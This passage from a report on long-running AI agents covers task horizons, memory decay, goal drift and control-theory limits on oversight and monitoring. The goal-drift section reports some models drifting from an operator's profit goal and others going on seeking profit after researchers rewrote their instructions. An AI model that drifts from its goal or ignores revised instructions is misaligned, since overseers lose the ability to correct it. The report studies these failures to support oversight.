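The study's projections for longer tasks are also unreliable. They start from an average r of 0.61 and give a success rate of 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. No single value of r could produce both projections, since the first requires about 0.90 and the second about 0.986.

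Averaging over very different cases might explain the discrepancy. Suppose a model gets every step right on half its tasks (r = 1) and most steps wrong on the other half (r = 0.22). Its average r is 0.61, yet it completes about half its tasks however long they are. Someone planning to leave an agent alone would need to know which half a task belongs to, which the average doesn't show.

### Agents can now do much longer tasks

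METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found that the length of task agents can complete is growing very rapidly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it would complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software. It also runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time.

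In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had risen from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to roughly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

This growth comes partly from agents repairing their own errors, contrary to the assumption that errors go unrepaired. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. An agent that can find its own bugs needs fewer outside checks.

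Self-correction may be harder when nothing shows the agent that it has made a mistake. In November, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But the models did less well on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful.

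A 16-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not by how long the agent worked alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does the horizon show that an agent could manage a clinic's records for a year, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas an agent in continuous use has to deal with the results of its earlier actions.

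A distant agent may also need to succeed far more than half the time. If the formula held and human time were proportional to the number of steps, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). The actual ratio can be much larger. It was almost 11 in the organisation's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, which used an older set of tasks and put the horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%.

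Differences between tasks are a likely reason. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its chance of success varied widely from task to task. If an operator could identify in advance the tasks on which an agent always succeeds, they could let the agent do those alone and give the others to people.

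METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short. As a rough estimate, the formula puts the 99% horizon at about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. The wide gap at 80% suggests the true figure could be even shorter.

Human time is also an imperfect stand-in for the number of steps. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take people two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

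The growth may be slower in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI to argue that the 80% horizon on the company's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Naam is a commentator arguing against those forecasts, but METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

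### What builds up in an agent's memory

An agent that serves the same person for months can't always reread every past conversation. Its software may instead summarise old conversations, keep notes or search a store of past text. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a set of tests called AgingBench to measure how such an agent deteriorates while its model's weights stay fixed. They describe four ways in which this can happen:

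- **Compression:** the agent loses a detail when it shortens its records, so that a specific dose of medicine becomes "a daily medication". The test counts how many facts are missing from memory at the end.
- **Interference:** similar entries get in the way of the right one, so that the agent confuses John Smith with John Smyth. The test measures how far accuracy falls on facts that are still in memory.
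- **Revision:** a fact changes, but the agent goes on using the old version. The test counts answers that give a version other than the current one.
- **Maintenance:** routine work on the system, such as moving its files, damages what it knew. The current test replaces the model that manages the memory and compares the result with an identical run without the replacement.

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, covered 14 models, from small open-weight ones to Claude Opus 4.7. No model was best on every measure. A personal assistant almost never broke the user's stated rules, but it increasingly got the underlying details wrong, and an operator watching only for broken rules would have missed those errors.

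Larger models were not consistently better at keeping a running total, such as a budget after many purchases. With the same basic form of summary, GPT-4o's average error was more than three times that of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Agents that managed their own files often saved the right information but did not look up enough of it before answering.

A later version of the paper uses six models, ten memory systems and redesigned tests, so its figures aren't comparable with those from May. Each artificial history contains 50 conversations. The user mentions personal facts in the first eight, and later conversations add similar facts about other people. The table shows how often three of the models gave the right answer after eight conversations and after all 50.

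| What the model can consult | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6-luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| A search of past conversations | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| Notes that the model keeps itself | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
| The latest conversation and a summary of the rest | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

A newer model's performance hardly declined when it had the whole history or its own notes. But no model could recover an answer that a summary had left out. The search system kept every word and still got worse, because it increasingly returned facts about the wrong person. Length may partly explain GPT-4o-mini's collapse when given the whole history, since 50 conversations come close to the most text it can accept at once.

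These results complicate Mittal's finding that models do better when they can see the full record. That study's tasks had at most 32 steps, so the full record was still short. When the record is as long as a book, an older model may do better with search or notes. A developer would have to test the particular model and memory system together, on histories as long as those the developer expects.

Accuracy depended on how often a detail had changed, rather than on the passage of time itself. In a separate experiment with 200 conversations, GPT-6-luna correctly answered 96% to 100% of questions about details the user had mentioned once and never changed. When a detail had changed 30 times, the model gave the current version only 32% of the time using the search system, and 83% with the whole history. With the whole history, it counted the changes correctly 92% of the time after six versions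 but only 6% after 30. An agent looking after a stable set of facts may therefore stay reliable for much longer than one managing a busy calendar.

In one example, an agent's memory failed suddenly without any outside event causing it. GPT-4o-mini kept notes for a user who had once mentioned being loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence. It recorded the brand as a "store" and soon began answering questions about cosmetics with a neighbour's favourite brand. After the 24th conversation, it deleted 86 notes in a single update and kept five. For a while it responded that it didn't know, but by the end it was confidently naming a brand that a friend of the user liked.

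The same wrong answer can also have different causes. Zhu and colleagues asked seven memory systems which bank worked with the user's budgeting app, and six named the bank that worked with someone else's app. When the model was given the relevant entries from each system's own store, three of the six answers were corrected, so those systems must have held the information but failed to find it. The other three were corrected only when the model saw the original conversations. Their records had lost the connection between the user's app and its bank, so neither a better search nor even a perfect model could recover it from them.

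Switching the model that maintains an agent's memory can help or harm that memory. When GPT-4o-mini took over notebooks that GPT-6-luna had been keeping, the notebooks lost 18 percentage points more of their early facts than they would have without the switch. When GPT-6-luna took over from GPT-4o-mini, they lost 21 points less. The results varied widely between histories, though, and switching made almost no difference for most of the other memory systems.

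Zhu and colleagues created artificial histories, and the answer to most of their questions is a single name or number. They acknowledge that nobody has yet checked the four mechanisms against weeks of real use. Users of a real assistant would also correct the mistakes they noticed, but an agent working alone would not get those corrections.

### Does an agent keep to its goal?

An agent with an accurate memory could still start working towards something other than what its operator asked for, which researchers call goal drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated investment fund. Each agent had standing instructions from its operator to maximise profit, while news and messages from colleagues pressed it to reduce emissions instead. The researchers scored drift from 0 (all money in the most profitable stocks) to 1 (all money in stocks chosen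 for low emissions).

GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps, but all seven newer models and variants, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3, showed little or no drift. This suggests that a moderately long run under pressure does not necessarily make a recent model abandon its goal.

The newer models did much worse when they took over the fund from GPT-4o-mini after those 30 steps and could see its record of drifting decisions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. An operator who replaces an agent's model but keeps its history may therefore pass on the old model's mistakes, much as the new model in AgingBench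 had to work with the notes it received.

Some of this drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the right goal only when it was told to use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held. In a harder version of the test, many agents bought the right stocks with new money but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered existing stocks, but it looks more like a failure to correct old holdings than a change of goal.

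Drift does not necessarily keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models moved away from a user's instructions during long conversations, and found that the gap levelled off. For example, if each turn adds ten points of drift and the model also sheds half of the drift it already had, the total will settle at 20 points. In the study, simple reminders of the goal lowered the level of drift. A program on the same machine as the agent could insert these reminders automatically, without a link to the developer.

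A reminder only repeats the original goal, and an operator may later want something different. Menon and colleagues warn that agents which hold firmly to a goal may also be harder to correct. In one of their experiments, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its standing instructions to ask for low emissions, without sending a message to announce the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The version of Claude that reasons at length did much better. An operator who gives a long-running agent new instructions therefore also has to check that its behaviour has changed.

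## How often must corrections arrive?

How often a system needs correcting depends on whether its errors shrink, stay the same or grow between corrections. Engineers who control machines over unreliable links have worked out how much contact each case requires, at least for very simple systems. Most of their theorems are about 20 years old and concern machines that obey known equations, but they are still useful for AI because they show what a developer would have to measure before leaving a system alone.

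### Errors that grow and errors that die out

Suppose a single number describes how far a system is from where it should be. At each step the old error is a times as large as before, and random disturbances add a little more:

new error = a × old error + noise

If a is below 1, each error dies out over time. Without any correction, the average squared error settles at q/(1 − a²), where q is the average squared size of the noise. This is 1.3q for a = 0.5 and 5.3q for a = 0.9. Corrections can lower this level, but they are not needed to keep it bounded.

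If a is exactly 1, old errors persist and new ones add to them, so the average squared error rises by q at every step. If a is above 1, old errors also grow, doubling in about seven steps when a = 1.1 and in fewer than two when a = 1.5.

*Drift No More?* found that drift from instructions levelled off during long conversations, as an error with *a* < 1 would. A fact that an agent has dropped from its notes is closer to *a* = 1, because the loss neither corrects itself nor causes further errors. If the agent writes new notes that rely on a mistaken one, *a* may be above 1.

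### When contact fails at random

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues studied how often measurements must arrive to limit a growing error, the gap between an estimate and the truth, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004). They were building wireless sensor networks at Berkeley that tracked moving vehicles, and the radio links often lost measurements. In their model, each measurement arrives with probability p, independently of the others. When one arrives, the tracking program corrects its estimate of the vehicle's position. Otherwise it projects the old estimate forward.

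The main result is easy to derive if the measurements are exact. Let V be the average squared error just before a measurement is due.

1. With probability p, the measurement arrives and removes the old error. Only new noise remains by the next step, so the squared error is q.
2. With probability 1 − p, nothing arrives. The error grows by a factor of a, its square grows by a², and the noise adds q.
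3. The average over both cases is: new V = (1 − p) × a² × V + q.

V therefore settles down only if (1 − p)a² is less than 1, which means that:

p > 1 − 1/a²

An inexact measurement leaves some error, but on average no more than its own noise, so the threshold stays the same. Measurements must arrive in more than 17% of steps for a = 1.1, 56% for a = 1.5, and 75% for a = 2. For a below 1, the formula gives a negative number, so no contact is needed.

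The change at the threshold is abrupt. With a = 1.5, V settles at 1.3q if 90% of measurements arrive and at 10q if 60% do. At 50% it never settles and grows by 12.5% a step. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a threshold of 36% at two similar arrival rates, one on each side, and the errors differed by about three orders of magnitude. (The text gives the rates as 30% and 40%, but the labels on the plots don't match.)

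For a system with several interacting variables, a is the growth factor of the fastest-growing one, and the formula gives only a lower bound on how much contact the system needs. Mo and Sinopoli later calculated the exact threshold for a wide class of such systems in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010).

The average can grow without limit even though the error is modest most of the time. With a = 1.5 and p = 0.6, ten silent steps in a row happen about once in 10,000 tries, but they multiply the error by 58. Rare long silences dominate the average, and squaring the error gives them even more weight. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) shows that the threshold differs between the average size of the error and the average of its square. Without squaring, the same derivation gives p > 1 − 1/a,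 or 33% for a = 1.5. Contact in 40% of steps could therefore be acceptable to an operator whose losses rise in proportion to the error, but not to one whose losses quadruple when the error doubles.

Large errors also remain a danger above the threshold. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that, when an unstable system is controlled over any of many noisy links, the probability of an error falls only as a power of its size, even with the best controller. Very large errors are therefore much more common than under a bell curve.

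Contact on a fixed timetable avoids the threshold. If a measurement arrives every tenth step, an error that grows by a factor of a = 1.5 per step grows 58-fold before it resets. If measurements arrived at random at the same average rate, the average squared error would grow without limit. A 58-fold error may still be too large in practice, but the operator knows the worst case and can plan for it.

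Outages also tend to come in bursts. In *Stabilization Over Markov Feedback Channels*, Coviello, Minero and Franceschetti analyse links whose quality depends on their recent quality. If an outage has the same chance of ending at each step, then by the same reasoning as before, that chance must exceed 1 − 1/a², however rarely outages begin. For a = 1.1, outages must last fewer than 5.8 steps on average. A link that averages a ten-step outage after every thousand good steps fails this test, even though it works 99% of the time. So a developer who knows only what fraction of the time a clinic is connected can't tell whether the connection is good enough.

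### How much a message must carry

Contact can also fail because each message contains too little information. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum for a link that never loses anything:

bits per step > log₂(a)

Suppose an operator knows only that the error lies within some range. After one step with a = 1.5, the range is 1.5 times as wide. From an R-bit message, the operator can learn which of 2^R equal parts of the range contains the error. The range shrinks overall only if 2^R is larger than a, which requires more than 0.585 bits per step. Over ten steps the range grows 58-fold, so six bits are enough to offset the growth because they distinguish 64 parts, while five bits distinguish only 32.

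Several groups proved versions of the theorem. Tatikonda and Mitter assumed disturbances of limited size, while Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, allowed disturbances of any size. If several independent errors are growing, the link must carry the sum of their minimum rates. The table compares the requirements for a single error.

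| Growth per step (a) | Contact needed to limit the average squared error | Contact needed to limit the average size of the error | Bits per step on a perfect link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | None | None |
| 1.1 | 17% | 9% | 0.138 |
| 1.25 | 36% | 20% | 0.322 |
| 1.5 | 56% | 33% | 0.585 |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 1 |

Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, showed how the two limits fit together. Silence multiplies the squared error by a², while a message of R bits can divide it by at most 4^R. For a link that delivers R bits with probability p and nothing otherwise, the condition is:

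a² × [(1 − p) + p/4^R] < 1

With a = 1.5 and contact in 60% of steps, one-bit messages are too short but two-bit messages are enough. Two-bit messages average 1.2 bits per step, about twice the minimum for a perfect link. If contact succeeds in only half the steps, no message is long enough. As R grows, the last term disappears and the condition becomes that of Sinopoli and colleagues, so longer messages can't make up for contact that is too rare.

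In event-triggered control, a system can save capacity by sending a message only when its error requires one. *Event-triggered control under time-varying rates* (2015) applies this method to links that are sometimes completely unavailable, for instance where an opponent interferes with communication. The system must send enough information before each outage to last until the link returns.

### Faults that stay hidden until a check

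Many faults don't grow but do harm until somebody finds them. A model might go on recommending a withdrawn drug, for example. Reliability engineers have a simple model for such cases. Hidden faults arise at a constant rate h, and a check every T days finds and repairs any fault. The chance that the system is faulty t days after a check is 1 − e^(−ht). Averaging this over the interval gives:

share of time faulty = 1 − (1 − e^(−hT))/(hT)

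If one fault arises every 200 days on average, the system is faulty 2.5% of the time with checks every 10 days, 7% with checks every 30 days, 21% with checks every 100 days and 54% with one check a year. For short intervals the share is roughly hT/2, where h is the fault rate and T is the time between checks, so halving the interval roughly halves the time spent faulty. PTC's *Lambda-Tau Calculations*, a page in a reliability-software manual, uses this approximation. Unlike a growing error, a hidden fault has no threshold at which control suddenly fails.

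According to PTC's *Failure with Periodic Inspection*, engineers commonly assume that a system is as good as new after each check and that checking takes no time. Both can be badly wrong. If each check has only a 50% chance of finding a fault, checking every ten days leaves the system faulty 7% of the time, nearly three times as much as with perfect checks. Checks may also never find some kinds of fault. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that tests can wear out a component, introduce new defects or lead someone to take the wrong component out of service. Tests also keep the testing team in practice.

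The rate of new faults may not be constant either. *Availability of periodically inspected systems with Markovian wear and shocks* models a unit that fails when accumulated damage passes a limit, though the failure may stay hidden until the next inspection. An agent whose notes gradually fill with outdated entries is more like this unit than like a unit whose faults arise at a constant rate. Its first few checks could all be clean, and the operator could still infer little from them about the next one.

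Backup units help less when the same fault can disable them all. NTNU's *Shock model*, a teaching page from a Norwegian university, gives a formula that can be applied to two units of which only one has to work. If each unit has one fault per 200 days and is checked every ten days, both are down at once about 0.08% of the time when their faults are independent, and about 0.33% when a tenth of the faults strike both. Two copies of the same language model would share most of their blind spots, so a second copy would add little protection against them.

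### When corrections arrive late

Sinopoli and colleagues note that a long delay amounts to a loss, because data must arrive in time to be used. Much earlier experiments with remote-controlled mechanical hands had shown how people cope with delay. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963), people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology picked up a small block with a hand that responded up to 3.2 seconds late. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reports further experiments with simple and complex tasks, in which most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They moved, waited to see the result and then moved again.

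The strategy makes the cost of delay predictable:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

If a task takes 20 seconds without delay but requires stopping eight times to wait for feedback, a three-second delay and a 0.2-second reaction time at each stop increase the total to about 46 seconds. With a 20-minute round trip, which is within the range for Mars, the same task takes more than two and a half hours. Delay most affects the parts of a task that need precision, because they require the most corrections.

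Operators could wait because the block stayed where it was. In a study of remote surgery, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They too began to move and pause, so the researchers set a time limit and a pace to prevent it. A bleeding patient or a moving car also limits how long an operator can wait.

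Delay is much more harmful when errors grow. Even with perfect contact, an operator whose information is five steps old can't allow for the disturbances since then. Those disturbances leave an average squared error of at least 1.3q if a = 0.5, 5q if a = 1 and 45q if a = 1.5.

Later experiments gave the remote machine simple automatic programs, which the operator called up one after another. This helped when the task was difficult to control directly. The machine handled errors that grew too quickly for a distant person to correct, while the operator chose the next action. Intermittent pictures also didn't seem to impair performance, so one link might have served several operators in turn.

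### Do the results carry over to AI?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies a similar model to AI oversight, describing it as a feedback loop in which people monitor, decide and intervene. In one of its examples, a radiologist overrides a diagnostic system's mistake and reports the pattern, which then goes to the vendor. The radiologist may correct a single reading within minutes, while a new version of the model could take months. A hospital cut off from the vendor can still correct individual readings, but it no longer gets new versions of the model.

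*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of an inspection schedule for AI agents. The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, people usually read through the agent's steps from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. The researchers used this pattern to build a model that places checks where they minimise the total expected time. The model has to balance the attention wasted by checking every step against the risk that, with only a final check, one early error can spoil everything after it.

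In a trial with 48 people, the model's schedule reduced completion time by about 14% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. This supports calculating how often to check. But a person was available throughout, long agent tasks typically last 10 to 30 minutes, and the model minimises time rather than harm. An agent running a clinic's records for a month may have no one to ask, and it can't always redo work from the first week.

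Control theory also assumes that somebody can measure the error. An engineer can often calculate a from the physics of a machine, but nobody has such a number for a language model. Errors in learned systems also don't grow at a steady rate. GPT-4o-mini, for example, deleted most of a user's notes in a single update. The speed can also vary greatly between subjects, as the decay rates in hospital and forum data show. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), a mathematical model of delegation, includes a supervisor who sees the AI's recommendation but not how much of it is error. A health worker reading a plausible diagnosis has much the same problem, so regular contact may not correct anything.

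Where developers can estimate how fast an error grows, the theory gives a rough rule. If contact comes at random moments, the average gap between contacts must be shorter than about 0.72 times the time the error takes to double. An error that doubles every 30 days would need contact more often than about every 22 days on average. With less contact, the theory predicts unlimited error, which in practice means the system ends up as bad as it can get, since accuracy can't fall below zero. A developer should treat this rule as the least contact that could work and plan for considerably more.

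The models also assume that contact fails independently of how the system is doing. Sinopoli and colleagues acknowledged that this was unrealistic even for their own pursuit games, where a vehicle near the edge of the sensor network is harder to observe. The dependence may be stronger for AI systems. For example, a flood can cut off a clinic's internet in the same week that it brings in patients with unfamiliar infections. Contact would then tend to fail when corrections were most needed, and the formula would understate how reliable the link has to be.

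An agent that decides when to ask for help breaks the assumption in another way. This can help, because an agent that recognises its doubts will make better use of scarce contact than it would if contact came at random times. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an agent that chooses between acting and asking, and proves that under certain conditions each move towards autonomy that benefits the agent leaves the human no worse off. But the proof requires the agent's incentives to line up with the human's in a particular way, and overseers often want to find out whether they do. The proof also doesn't help with an agent that is confidently wrong and so doesn't ask.

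Corrections also have to work. Suppose messages get through in 90% of steps, the person notices half of the errors, and 80% of attempted fixes succeed. Effective corrections then arrive in only 36% of steps (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8), which is too few for an error with a = 1.5, even though the link is reliable. The person may become less likely to notice errors over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a capable system erodes the skills needed to oversee it, leaving people least prepared for the rare cases that matter most. An operator who supervises many systems may also be too busy to respond. Some corrections arrive but have no effect; Qwen3-235B, for example, kept seeking profit after researchers rewrote its instructions.

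It is also unclear how much information a correction to an AI system must carry. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) estimates that a person conveys about one or two bits by comparing two answers during training. That would be more than enough for a machine with one error growing at a = 1.5, but a language model can go wrong in many ways at once, and nobody has a list of them from which to calculate the total number of bits needed.

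*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) derives a minimum error for this kind of feedback. If people's feedback must identify one of M possible sets of values but can convey only C bits about which one is right, the chance of picking the wrong one is at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂(M). With 1,024 possibilities and four bits, that is 50%. Collecting more data through the same limited channel doesn't remove this minimum. The result treats human values as a set of distinct options, so it is more useful as a warning about vague feedback than for calculating how much feedback a particular system needs.

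Some errors can't be corrected, however good the link to the agent is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that act in digital and physical settings, points out that if an agent asks only after an irreversible action, it is notifying the person rather than giving them control. More frequent checks can limit how many such actions follow, but they don't undo the first one. Before an agent deletes an archive or injects a drug, the person has to decide whether it should, and the agent has to wait if the link is down.

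## What can the developer still see?

An error must be noticed before anyone can correct it. To notice a decline, a developer needs telemetry that records the system's inputs and outputs, a baseline of its earlier performance, and the correct answers for at least a sample of cases. Someone must also be able to act on the result, which is a separate problem.

A broken link cuts off the telemetry, but restoring it may not help much, because there are usually fewer correct answers to check against than records to check. A program like the Ugandan clinic's assistant can log a patient's symptoms and its own list of likely diseases within seconds. But it may take a laboratory test to find out whether the patient had malaria, and many patients never have one.

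### How many cases does somebody have to check?

Suppose a health worker checks ten of a model's answers each week, and the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. The health worker would find an average of one error a week before the decline and one and a half after it, so a week with two errors doesn't show that the model has become less accurate.

To work out how many checked cases are enough, a statistician first fixes two risks. In a common choice, the test raises a false alarm no more than 5% of the time if accuracy hasn't fallen, and catches a real fall 80% of the time. If p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one, the number of cases needed is roughly:

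n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

By this calculation, the health worker would need to check about 250 cases, which would take 25 weeks, to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. Over those cases, the unchanged model would make about 25 errors and the worse one 37 or 38. The health worker would raise the alarm at about 33 errors.

| Fall in accuracy | Checked cases needed | Time at ten a week |
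|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 2 weeks |
| 90% to 80% | 70 | 7 weeks |
| 90% to 85% | 250 | 25 weeks |
| 90% to 88% | 1,470 | Nearly 3 years |
| 99% to 98% | 790 | 18 months |

Ten checks a week would soon expose a collapse like the forum classifier's, but they would miss the gradual decline of the hospital models for years. Very reliable systems are also hard to monitor. A fall in accuracy from 99% to 98% doubles the number of errors, but it would take 18 months to detect because errors are still rare.

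These figures are optimistic because they assume that every checked case came after the fall and that the old accuracy is known exactly. If the old accuracy were instead estimated from a sample of the same size, each sample would need about 540 cases. The Ugandan assistant's test used ten cases, far too few for a baseline that could detect small declines. In the planned study of 500 patients, a score of 90% would have a margin of error of about three points either way. If only this test can find a fault, the wait has the same effect as a long gap between checks in the inspection formula.

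Pooling results from several sites shortens the wait. If 25 clinics use the same model and each checks ten cases a week, the developer gets 250 checked cases a week and can quickly detect a problem that affects all the clinics, such as a new treatment guideline. Pooling doesn't help with a problem at one clinic. If accuracy falls by five points at one clinic out of 25, the average falls by only 0.2 points, which would take about 140,000 cases to detect. The developer would have to look at that clinic's results separately, which would again mean waiting 25 weeks. Disconnected clinics can't pool their results unless somebody carries the data out.

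### Answers that arrive late or never

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources. Fifteen sources report that correct answers are unavailable for monitoring, and eight propose at least a partial solution. The answers may come late, never come, or disappear because somebody acted on the model's warning.

The suicide-risk models described earlier predict what will happen within a year, so nobody can confirm a low-risk prediction until the year is over. If a sepsis model correctly warns of sepsis and the staff treat the patient early, the patient may never develop the full condition, and the warning will look like a false alarm in the records. The choice of which cases to check can also mislead, because a busy health worker will naturally check the answers that look odd, and the error rate among those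 will be higher than it is overall.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes comparing a model's outputs directly with the correct answers as the most appealing way to monitor it, but often unfeasible. It gives the example of Zillow, an American property company that used a model to value houses and closed its home-buying business in 2021. A company that buys a house learns only later how much it can sell the house for, however good its connection to the model.

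Language models add another difficulty because many of their answers have no single correct version, so developers often have a second language model grade the first. Suppose this judge marks 10% of good answers as bad and 10% of bad answers as good. If the share of good answers falls from 90% to 85%, the measured share will fall from 82% to 78%, and detecting the change will take about 600 graded cases instead of 250. This may still be practical, since a program can grade every case. But the calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. If the judge is an old model on the same disconnected machine, its training may also predate a new guideline, and it will then keep approving outdated answers.

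### What inputs and outputs can reveal

Even without correct answers to check against, a developer can compare this month's inputs and outputs with last month's. This can reveal a broken sensor, a form whose fields have changed, an influx of older patients or a model that has started giving one diagnosis unusually often. In the Thai eye clinics, a count of rejected photographs would have shown a problem with the pictures, but not whether the system's diagnoses were right.

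Such statistics can't detect every decline. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any statistic calculated without correct answers depends only on the inputs, since the model's outputs also follow from them. If the mix of inputs stays the same, so does the statistic, apart from chance variation, even if the correct answers have changed completely. In the paper's test of pure concept shift, every indicator showed a change of exactly zero. This result illustrates the limit but was to be expected, because the test changed only the correct answers, which the indicators don't use.

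In the invented clinic from the discussion of ageing, an alarm based on inputs would have correctly sounded when more adults arrived and accuracy fell. It would also have sounded when more children arrived, even though accuracy had risen. It would not have sounded when the new guideline cut accuracy, because the same kinds of patients were coming with the same symptoms and getting the same advice as before.

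False alarms are common in practice as well. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), an earlier review by Naveed and most of the same co-authors, notes that shifts found by comparing data may not affect overall performance. Their 2026 review adds that seasonal variation and noise can be hard to distinguish from real drift, and that badly set thresholds produce so many alerts that engineers tire and stop paying attention. A distant site with one technician can't handle many false alarms.

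Some newer methods try to estimate whether a change matters. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, which compares several versions of a model that all fit the training data. If the versions disagree on new cases, those cases probably lie outside what the model has learned. D3M doesn't need the original training data once the model is in use, which suits a small device or a developer who can't hand over patients' records. But it reliably distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones only under certain assumptions, and its detection rates varied noticeably between runs.

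Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, propose a method for estimating a model's current accuracy when the cases it handles change slowly. The method bases its estimate on how the cases have moved away from the original ones, and calculates how uncertain that estimate is. When the uncertainty grows too large, it picks a few cases for a person to check. In the experiments, it estimated accuracy better than existing methods under several kinds of gradual change, and chose more useful cases to check.

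A clinic that can check only ten cases a week should probably pick some of them at random. After a new guideline comes out, the model will be as confident in its outdated advice as it was before, so a method that sends only uncertain cases to a person could keep missing the cases where the right answer has changed.

### What monitoring covers in practice

Most work on monitoring concerns systems that are easy to reach. Naveed and colleagues found many sources on monitoring models in the cloud or on an organisation's own servers, but only one on edge devices. That source examined monitors for AI components inside safety-critical systems. They conclude that little is known about monitoring where connections and computing power are limited.

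The gap may be narrower than the review suggests, because the review included only English-language sources about systems that practitioners had built or used, and its search terms did not include "edge". Engineers who monitor vehicles or medical devices may also describe their work in other terms. But evidence on monitoring is limited even for well-connected systems. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it in live use. Most of the 45 were industry sources, mainly the websites of companies selling the tools.

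The review also suggests that people tend to monitor what is easy to measure. Changes in the inputs were among the most frequently monitored properties, while only two of the 94 sources monitored concept shift, the change that doesn't show up in the inputs. No source monitored a whole system, from incoming data to effects on users. Monitoring software could therefore show no problem at a clinic whose staff misread correct advice.

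The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked practitioners about such problems. It held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They divide monitoring into six categories:

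| Category | What monitoring checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether its machines and software provide a steady service |
| Human factors | How people interact with it, and whether its outputs are clear and useful to them |
| Security | Whether it is open to attack or misuse |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines |
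| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects benefit people |

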